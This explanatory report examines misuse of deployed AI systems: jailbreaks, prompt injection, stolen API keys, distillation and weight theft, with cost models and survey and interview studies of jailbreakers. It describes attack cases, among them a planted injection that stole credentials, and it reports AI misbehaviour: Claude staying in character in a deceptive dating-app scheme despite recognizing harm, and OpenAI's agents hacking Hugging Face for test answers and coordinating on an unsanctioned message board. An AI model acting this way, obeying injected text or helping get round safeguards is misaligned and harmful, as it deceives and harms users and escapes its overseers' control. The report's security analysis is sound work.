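# Who tries to misuse deployed AI systems, and why: jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft

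## The ways to misuse a deployed AI system, and the difficulty of counting them

A deployed AI system is a model that people outside its developer can use through an app, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check accounts, and ban customers who break the terms. People misuse the system despite these safeguards or in ways they do not cover. Some want help that the model would refuse to give. Others want to make an assistant act against its user's interests or to use a model on someone else's account, and rival developers may want a copy of the model.

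Much of what outsiders know about the misuse of AI systems comes from threat reports, in which a developer or security firm describes misuse that it found and stopped. One example is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes threat actors, meaning people or groups that a security team has identified as behind a harmful operation. Its cases include four of the five routes to misuse. An example of the fifth, copying a model's files, is a 2024 leak from a French company.

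### Five routes

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse. Anthropic describes a mild, borderline case. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to run a propaganda operation through a local radio station, and had it help score the station's staff and recommend whom to fire. Claude's objection was the only obstacle. When it flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and carried on, ending up with a loyalty test that looked like a staff review. Claude refused a worse request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. Some jailbreaks, called universal jailbreaks, work on most forbidden requests of a given kind, so people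 can reuse them.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants text where a model will read it, such as in a web page or an email, to make the model act against the person it is working for. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a page in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the reader's mail. In the case Anthropic described, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the sandbox (a closed-off computer for running tests) that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and obtained the vendor's live credentials for several AI providers. Training a model to disregard planted instructions can stop such an attack, and so can limiting what the model can reach if the training fails, for example by keeping live credentials out of the sandbox.

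Those credentials included API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. In the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys. The hacktivist then spent a month attacking European parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The targets lost their data, and the keys' owners were left with the bill and, at first, the blame, because the traffic appeared to be theirs. Account checks are meant to prevent unauthorised use, but here they were checking the keys' owners instead of the hacktivist.

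Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It becomes illicit when a rival does it covertly and against the provider's terms. Anthropic says the largest campaign it has measured came from operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who exchanged more than 151 million requests and answers with Claude between May and July 2026. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba got training material for its Qwen models, and Anthropic lost part of its lead. The operators faced account checks, filters that look for patterns of extraction, and summaries shown in place of the model's full reasoning. Distillers get round account checks through resellers, which use their own accounts to pass customers' requests to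 a model, often to evade bans or regional limits. China has publicly rejected the American accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Early in 2024, the weights of a model of unknown origin, nicknamed Miqu, spread from the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked them, as VentureBeat and Dataconomy (2024) reported. The leak resulted from a failure of the customer's control over its own staff. The file was a compressed copy of an old model, with a watermark that could help Mistral identify it but not recover it. In early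 community tests that The Decoder described, the leaked model matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had released openly. The leak had much the same effect as publishing the weights for download, as developers of open-weight models do, but without Mistral's consent.

### Routes that are easy to confuse

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work because a model takes instructions from text. In a jailbreak, the user writes that text, and the safeguards protect other people from the user. A prompt injection is written by someone else, and its victim is the user or the company that deployed the model. An injected instruction need not ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding an email or reading out a password is a normal task when the owner asks for it, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects won't catch the same request from an attacker.

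A thief with a stolen key still sends every request to the provider's computers, where the model can refuse, filters still run and the provider can cancel the key. None of these protections applies if the thief steals the model's weights and runs a copy on their own machines. The criminal who emptied the vendor's sandbox also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. Success would have given the criminal access to the model until somebody noticed. Some thefts from AI companies involve neither access nor weights. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports the conviction of Linwei Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about the chips and software on which Google trains and runs its models.

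Distillation can also be mistaken for theft of weights, since both can leave a rival with a model that behaves like the original. A distiller collects the model's answers and pays to train an imitation on them, whereas a weight thief copies the file and has the original at once. The safeguards are lost in both cases. Anthropic says that Claude's do not carry over to a model that another laboratory distils from it. A distillation campaign can leave millions of requests in the provider's logs, while copying a file may leave a single entry in access records. A laboratory can also avoid sending any requests by buying logs of other customers' conversations with the model, a practice that both Tom's Hardware and Anthropic describe.

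A good deal of misuse needs no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid for the conversations with in-app coins. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude answered in character. In a few, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still stayed in character.

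Distillers' requests can look just as innocent. Anthropic gives an approximation of one that asks for careful, expert data analysis, as thousands of honest customers might. It is recognizable as distillation only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. When the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, its staff pasted the attacker's commands into commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The wording of a request is therefore weak evidence of whether it is misuse.

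That break-in was not itself misuse. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) was running the test with the models' refusals reduced and its usual filters off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts the episode as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

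### Why "how often" has no single answer

Anyone measuring how often people misuse AI systems must first specify whether they are counting attempts, successes or harms. An attempt is a request made to get a forbidden result, and it succeeds if the model produces that result. Harm occurs if the attacker then uses the result in a way that leaves somebody worse off.

How often a model does what its misusers ask can be a poor guide to whether they achieve their aims. One laboratory that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning sent it more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and the vast majority failed. But the laboratory needed only a few techniques that worked, and it then built a larger campaign on them. Claude helped a French advertising agency publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found little sign that real people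 engaged with most of them.

Assessing harm also means estimating uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. The radio station in Bangui reached real listeners every day, far more than the French agency seems to have reached. But according to investigators Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the station in 2017, years before anyone could have used Claude. Some of its propaganda would have gone out anyway, so AI does not account for the station's whole audience.

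Even after deciding which kind of event to count, researchers still have to choose a unit. The dating-app case could be counted as one studio, more than 20 apps, 4,700 characters, 25,000 people or about 2.36 million messages. Each figure fairly describes the same two weeks, and a chart of "AI misuse" could rise or fall depending on which one it uses.

Laboratory tests avoid some of this trouble. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They can report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the forbidden result, given a stated number of tries and a stated judge of what counts. They know the total because they made all the attempts. These tests measure how easily an attack works when someone tries it, but not how many people try. That is harder to measure because developers rarely publish the total number of requests.

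Suppose a chatbot company announces that it detected 500 jailbreak attempts in spring and 1,000 in autumn. The number detected is the number of requests, multiplied by the share that are jailbreak attempts, multiplied by the share of those attempts that the company catches. The count would double if any one of these doubled and the others stayed the same.

| | Requests | Attempts per 10,000 requests | Attempts | Share caught | Detected | Missed |
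|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 1,500 |
| Autumn, if the threat has risen | 20 million | 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Autumn, if detection has improved | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Autumn, if the company has more users | 40 million | 1 | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If detection has improved, the company misses fewer attempts than it did in spring, and the alarming headline reflects an improvement. If the company has more users, the average user is no more likely to attack than before, but people still face twice as many attacks. The company knows how many requests it received and how many attacks it detected, but it can only guess what share of attacks it caught. It can have red-teamers attack the system and count how many attempts its filters catch, but this only helps with the kinds of attacks red-teamers think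 of.

The published figures on distillation are hard to interpret for the same reason. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In September it reported more than 12.1 million over 14 days in July, about eighty times as many. DeepSeek may well have stepped up its copying, but Anthropic had also improved its detection. Anthropic also says that by then DeepSeek was passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, which would add traffic of a different kind. Better detection probably doesn't explain all of so large an increase, but nobody can tell from these two figures how much it does explain.

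Misuse can also go undetected. The hacktivist's traffic was mixed in with that of the keys' rightful owners. When a criminal runs an open-weight model at home, the model's developer gets no record of it. Anthropic began looking into the radio operation after a tip from outside investigators, and might otherwise have found it much later or never. Anthropic also says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse"; it chose them because they were notable or new. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

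No single party sees a case from start to finish. A developer can watch someone use its model to write propaganda or malware but, as Anthropic says of influence operations, loses sight of the operation once it goes live. The victim sees the damage but often cannot tell which model was used, or whether a person was behind it. When Hugging Face published its first account of the July break-in, it wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own, so a count of AI misuse completed in the meantime would have wrongly included the break-in.

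## What attackers gain and pay by each route

Counts of detected misuse omit undetected misuse, so they are a poor guide to which routes attackers prefer. Another approach is to work out which routes would be worthwhile for an attacker, given the potential gain, the chance of success, the money and effort required, and the consequences of being caught.

### When an attack is worth trying

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. Suppose an offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability q of being convicted and receiving a punishment equivalent to losing F. The offender ends up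 with Y − F with probability q and with Y otherwise, an average of Y − q·F.

Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, applied a similar test to computer crime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Herley pointed out that two billion internet users cannot each face their own attacker who will try everything, as security engineers traditionally imagine, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Attackers have to choose, and those who want money need an average gain that exceeds their costs. That average includes failed attempts, and the costs include finding victims and turning access into money.

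Combining the two tests gives a rule. An attack is worth trying when

p·V − C − q·F

is greater than what the attacker would get from the best alternative. Here p is the chance that the attack works, V is what success is worth, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance that someone catches the attacker, and F is the penalty. The alternative may be another route, an honest job or doing nothing.

V is easy to overestimate. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords, which are cheap to collect but hard to profit from because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves need "money mules" who accept a reversible payment and send on an irreversible one, and each mule can be used for only one or two transactions. Likewise, a fraudster who gets a jailbroken model to write a convincing email still needs victims and a way to collect their money. V is therefore only the profit that the model's help adds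 to the fraud, which may be a small part of the total.

### Jailbreaking a hosted model or downloading an open one

Suppose a criminal wants help worth $1,000 with a task that a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's computers) would refuse. A jailbreak works half the time and takes $200 worth of effort, and the risk of a ban or a police report costs another $50 on average. The criminal could instead download an open-weight model, whose help is worth only $600 because the model is less capable. It nearly always complies and costs $100 to run, and no provider monitors its use. These figures are invented, as are the two variations at the bottom of the table.

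| | V | p | C | q·F | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of the hosted model | $1,000 | 0.5 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| Open-weight model | $600 | 0.95 | $100 | $0 | $470 |
| Weaker open-weight model | $300 | 0.95 | $100 | $0 | $185 |
| Jailbreak after the provider improves its safeguards | $1,000 | 0.4 | $200 | $50 | $150 |

The criminal does better with the open-weight model than with the jailbreak, by $220. If the open-weight model's help were worth only about $368, both options would bring in $250, and below that the jailbreak would be better. The jailbreak would also catch up if it worked 72% of the time. The second and third rows show no penalty, but that covers only what a provider could do. Police may still arrest the criminal for what they do with the help, but that risk is about the same with either model, so it doesn't affect the choice.

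Now suppose that the only open-weight model is the weaker one, with help worth $300. The criminal chooses the jailbreak, which brings in $250 instead of $185. If the provider then improves its safeguards so that only 40% of jailbreaks work, the criminal switches to the open-weight model and is only $65 worse off. The safeguards still reduce the help that the criminal can expect to receive, from $500 worth (half of $1,000) to $285 worth. But the provider would overestimate its success if it judged by how many jailbreaks had disappeared from its logs.

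Tests support the high p and low C of the open-weight option, at least for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts were enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI's experience with the earlier model is consistent with their results.

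AISI also compared running costs. A simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Harder jobs cost more. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would profit only by making more than that from an exploit before the update arrived.

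### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much an attacker gives up by using an open-weight model depends partly on how far such models trail closed ones, whose weights are private. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of capability. The gap in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of around three months for October 2025.

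Raschka (2026) gives newer figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting each open-weight model's lag from the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, but outsiders could not have jailbroken those.

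The lag may soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, gives an estimate of up to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it. If open-weight models do fall further behind, jailbreaking a hosted model will become more attractive, so a company that successfully defends against distillation could see some attackers return to its own models.

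A model's average ability across many subjects matters less to an attacker than its ability at the task they want done. On hacking, AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October.

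How much a lag of some months lowers V may depend on the task. On AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested both models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker may therefore lose little by using the open-weight model for a short task, but loses more if the model has to carry out a whole attack alone.

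Attackers can also wait, because a task that only a closed model can do today will probably be within reach of an open-weight one later. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It would not predict whether open-weight models would match them. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete exploits without human help.

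### Defenders switch models too

People with legitimate work to do face the same choice when a hosted model refuses. After commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, its staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says this let them work through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when it would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. The safeguards had cut p to almost nothing for these users, but the next best model was good enough for the job.

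Hugging Face did not consider this an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) describes a dispute over the wider lesson. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, the director of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger case on resources, since Hugging Face had the engineers and computers to switch models in the middle of an emergency, and a hospital may well lack them.

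Providers can reduce this burden on defenders by giving people they trust access that others do not get. Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to such a group. Fasano and colleagues report that the group used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Attacks that work more than once

Each jailbreak in the example above served a single task. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost. Spam is scalable, but guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs is not, because the attacker has to research each victim. A universal jailbreak similarly makes misuse scalable, since it may be hard to find but is easy to reuse.

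Suppose, again with invented figures, that finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 and raises the chance of success in the first example from 50% to 75%. Each task then brings in $250 more on average, so the jailbreak pays for itself after 40 tasks unless the developer patches it first. If the patch comes after 30 tasks, the finder loses $2,500. The finder cannot know in advance when the patch will come. If each use has a 5% chance of revealing the jailbreak to the developer, then on average it lasts 20 uses and the finder loses $5,000. If the chance is 2.5%, the finder breaks even on average.

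Investing in a universal jailbreak looks worse to an attacker who already has a good open-weight model. The jailbreak raises the net gain from the hosted model to $500 a task, only $30 more than the $470 from the open-weight model, so it would take 334 tasks to recover the $10,000. Competitions and bounty programmes give a better idea of what such jailbreaks cost, but the number of tasks needed to recover that cost will always depend on what other model the attacker could use.

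Few people have hundreds of forbidden tasks of their own, so someone who finds a jailbreak has a reason to sell it. But selling it makes it more likely to be discovered. Herley notes that scalable attacks are very visible and alert both defenders and competing attackers. A buyer can also pass the jailbreak on for free, so the seller has a reason to offer a finished service and keep the wording secret.

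### Routes for which an open-weight model is no substitute

Someone who plants a prompt injection wants what the victim's assistant can reach, such as private email, and an open-weight model cannot supply that. Planting text on a public web page is easy, but most of the assistants that read it may ignore it or have nothing worth taking. Tailoring the text to one company's assistant takes work, so the attacker has to choose targets well, which can be hard. Herley shows that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim can compete with mass attacks only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can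 see who they are.

A stolen API key is easier to profit from than a stolen bank password, because the thief can use the model straight away or sell access to it. The thief saves roughly what that use would have cost, for as long as the key works. The key also lowers q by giving the thief some cover, as it did for the hacktivist who attacked European parties.

Distillers gain training material that they would otherwise have to produce or buy. They need many answers but no specific one, so an occasional refusal matters little, as does losing one account if they have hundreds. A provider can hinder them more by raising C across the whole campaign or by hiding the reasoning that makes the answers valuable.

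### Why stolen weights pay only for a few

A leading model's weights are a visible target with a lot of value in one place, so they can be worth a large effort to steal. But they are useless without suitable chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 1,000 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware lists the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip as 288 gigabytes and that of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT as 144, so it would take at least four of Nvidia's chips or seven of Huawei's just to hold the model. A small criminal group might rent that many for a few hours, but using the model enough to recover the cost of a difficult theft would be harder.

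Suppose a theft costs $5 million, another invented figure. With the safeguards removed, the stolen model gives help worth $1,000 in 95% of tasks, and each task costs $100 to run. The average net gain is $850 a task, $380 more than with the first open-weight model. The thief would need about 13,200 tasks to recover the $5 million, even without counting the risk of prison. The advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. If that takes four months, the thief has to run about 110 tasks a day to break even.

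A government with a large hacking operation could do that, and so could a company that serves the model to paying customers. A rival laboratory could also study the weights or train them further. But even laboratories can run short of chips. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu delayed releases for this reason. A thief without chips needs a buyer who has them, and the sale is difficult because the buyer will want to test the model first and could then keep the copy without paying.

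An insider who already has access may need almost no money or effort to steal a model. The employee who leaked Mistral's Miqu model, for example, did not have to break into anything.

### Four predictions

If attackers reason in roughly this way, they should take the easiest route that is good enough. When a plain request works, most will make one rather than try anything ingenious. It would count against this if attackers regularly built elaborate jailbreaks for tasks that a free model would do just as well.

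As safeguards on hosted models get stronger, some attackers should switch to weaker open-weight models. Those models would then turn up more often in criminal operations, mainly for tasks within their abilities. For harder tasks, attackers would have to keep trying to jailbreak hosted models or give up. A developer's own records are poor evidence of this shift, because the developer can't see what attackers do after they leave.

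Universal jailbreaks and ready-made access probably find buyers because they can be reused, while a jailbreak that works only once is hardly worth advertising. Prices on criminal markets probably also depend on how long the jailbreak or access is likely to keep working, so quick patching should lower them.

Few people will probably try to steal weights, and most who do will probably have a lot of money or work for someone who does. Insiders are the likely exception.

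### Motives without a price

Attackers often can't estimate their chances of success, although these calculations assume they can. In the first example, an attacker who believes that a jailbreak works half the time, when it really works one time in ten, expects to make $250 but loses $150 on average. Becker did not assume that offenders know everything or calculate quickly. Attackers decide based on what they believe p is, so false beliefs can keep unprofitable attacks going for a while. Herley contrasts press accounts of easy billions in cybercrime with the most detailed study of spam, which estimated spammers' total worldwide revenue at tens of millions of dollars a year.

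In the formula, doubling the chance of capture, q, also deters exactly as much as doubling the penalty, F. Becker reports estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, and in these the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. If people who misuse AI are similar, a provider would do better to catch more of them than to punish them more harshly. But these estimates concern crimes such as robbery and burglary, and an attacker who can open a new account in minutes may not care much about being caught or punished.

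V can also include rewards that have no market price. This addresses a more serious objection, that many people attack AI systems out of curiosity, for status or for a political cause. Becker counted an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", which can include the pleasure of beating a filter. Herley observes that attackers who do not want money have often achieved their goal once they get in, and may need only a few screenshots as proof.

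If V can include any satisfaction, however, a large enough V can explain any attack after the fact. The formula is more useful for predicting what the same people would do if p fell or an alternative requiring less money or effort appeared, though the prediction still depends on their motives. A person who jailbreaks for the challenge gains nothing from an open-weight model that complies at once, and may value success more as safeguards get harder to beat. The prediction that better safeguards will move attackers to weaker models therefore applies only to those who want the help itself, and how much it matters depends on how many such attackers there are.

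## Surveys, interviews and chat logs on why people jailbreak

A British survey gives a first estimate of how many people jailbreak AI systems to get help they would otherwise be refused, and how many do it for fun or the challenge. Interviews, shared prompts and chat logs show more of what jailbreakers do, though much of that material comes from 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

### How many ordinary users try

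For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers invited these regular users to a longer questionnaire and kept 906 responses after excluding people who rushed or failed a quality check.

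Grosse and Ebert asked about jailbreaking without using the term. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer or do a task, for example by replying that it was not allowed to answer. They then asked the people who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first".

| | People | Share of the 834 with an answer about refusals |
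|---|---|---|
| Had never met a refusal | 483 | 58% |
| Had met at least one refusal | 351 | 42% |
| Had tried once to get round a refusal | 114 | 14% |
| Had tried several times | 117 | 14% |

In all, 231 people had tried jailbreaking. The paper gives their share of users as both a fourth and 28%, because 231 is 25.5% of the full sample of 906 but 27.7% of the 834 people in the table. If the sample is representative, about 9% of all British adults had tried it by mid-2024. That figure leaves out attempts by people who used chatbots less than once a week.

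About two thirds of people who had met a refusal had tried to get past one. Trying again takes a few seconds of typing, and the provider will rarely punish it. In the rule from the previous section, C and q·F are therefore both close to zero, so even a mild wish for the answer is enough to make someone try.

### What they wanted

The questionnaire offered three motives, and people could choose more than one. Of the 231 who had tried, 129 were exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 did it for fun, and 120 wanted information it had refused to give. Grosse and Ebert originally planned to offer only two motives, but volunteers in a trial run suggested adding boundary testing, which became the most common answer by a small margin.

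Many people had more than one motive, with 65 choosing two and 38 choosing all three. The paper reports that 191 people had a single motive, but the totals for each motive add up only if the number was 126. Based on those totals, about 109 people, or 47% of those who had tried, wanted only to have fun or test limits. A little over half wanted information, at least partly. These are the people who might settle for an open-weight model if a hosted one became harder to jailbreak.

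Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other believed the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

Men were twice as likely as women to have tried (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). Some of this gap could come from how they use chatbots. At every age, more men than women used one in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment, and playing around may lead to more refusals. Among those who had tried, 35% of the women (21 of 60) gave fun as a reason, compared with almost 60% of the men. But the overall differences in motive between the sexes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

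The newest and longest-standing users had tried jailbreaking more often than those in between. Long-standing users have had more time to run into refusals, and perhaps new users test a chatbot's limits when they first start using it. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots also tried more often, while age made no clear difference. When Grosse and Ebert put these characteristics into a single statistical model, none of them predicted who would jailbreak.

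### What respondents may have counted

Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as an attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. Their figure includes people who failed, and they count someone who reworded a question the same as someone who pasted in a long prompt from a forum.

Some respondents may not have met a real refusal. When Grosse and Ebert asked how they had noticed the refusal, 199 people said that the chatbot had shown its policy, but 47 had seen an error message, and others wrote that the chatbot had said it could not do the task. An error may just be a fault, and a chatbot may be unable to do something that its developer would allow, so getting past either obstacle would not count as a jailbreak.

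The survey also misses some jailbreakers. It asked only people who remembered a refusal whether they had tried to get round it, so it left out anyone who always opens with a jailbreak and never sees a refusal. Others may not have admitted to jailbreaking, although the survey was anonymous. Respondents could report a harmful purpose only by writing it in, so somebody who wanted malware would probably have chosen "to obtain desired information", the same answer as somebody who wanted help with a crime novel.

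These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the answers which is larger. The survey is good evidence that getting round refusals was common among regular users in 2024, but much weaker evidence that a quarter of them had done something a security team would recognise as a jailbreak. Grosse and Ebert also have doubts about the word "jailbreak", and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better.

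### Enthusiasts who explained themselves

Some people put much more work into jailbreaking. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and mostly shared the results in public. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), software engineers, academics, an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google.

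Inie and colleagues asked these people open questions instead of giving them a list of motives, and invited them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. They then tagged more than 2,000 passages from almost 27 hours of recordings, using 265 different tags such as curiosity, challenge or popularity. They grouped the tags into 16 categories, including motivation, and built their account from these. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory, and use it to find out what kinds of motive exist. It can't show how common each one is, and Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers. One of the interviewees also joined the researchers to help with the tagging. He knew the field well, but may have viewed it more favorably than an outsider would.

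Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then getting trapped in trial and error for an hour or two. Many also had more serious worries. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his company's models under control. Another wanted to warn developers that some products should not exist until someone fixes prompt injection.

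Interviewees also mentioned money and status. A few worked on professional red teams, and one hoped to be hired for this sort of work. Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write an article about it.

Several people played games in which they tried to get a model to produce a particular output, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, ways to evade tax, instructions for raising the dead or a plan to turn the world into paper clips. One person challenged friends and family to play. A provider that saw only the request for a drug recipe could not have known that it came from a game.

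### Why they rarely mention gain

One reason is how Inie and colleagues found these people. They were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, and they started with the most active posters. Someone who makes money from a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, while people who publish give up that income and get attention and respect instead. The researchers were therefore bound to find people who cared about those rewards.

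The timing probably mattered as well. ChatGPT was weeks old, and for the first time people could attack a computer system in ordinary language and see a funny or shocking result at once. Some of the people drawn by the novelty presumably leave once it wears off.

Inie and colleagues also define the activity, which they call red-teaming, as inherently non-malicious, and they admit that interviewees would be unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Their study therefore can't show that skilled jailbreakers in general mean no harm. It does show that skill and effort don't prove bad intent, because the interviewees had both and most of them wanted to explore, play or warn others.

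The interviews could not reach criminals, or anyone else who develops jailbreaks in private. We also learn little from them about people who try a jailbreak once and forget about it. Few of the 28 interviewees were women, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part. The study also came too early to cover most of those who now attack models for prize money or bounties.

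### Jailbreaks that people shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

At least one jailbreak was posted by each of 803 accounts. Shen and colleagues concluded that most were amateurs, because almost four fifths posted only one. Only 28 accounts were active for more than 100 days. The most productive account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they appeared.

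Few of the jailbreaks spread widely. The researchers grouped them by wording into 131 families, and about nine in ten families had fewer than nine jailbreaks. These small families lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. People seem to have passed on the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest.

One family of jailbreak prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it publicly, where the developer might notice. They behaved as the cost model would predict and were less open than the enthusiasts in the interviews.

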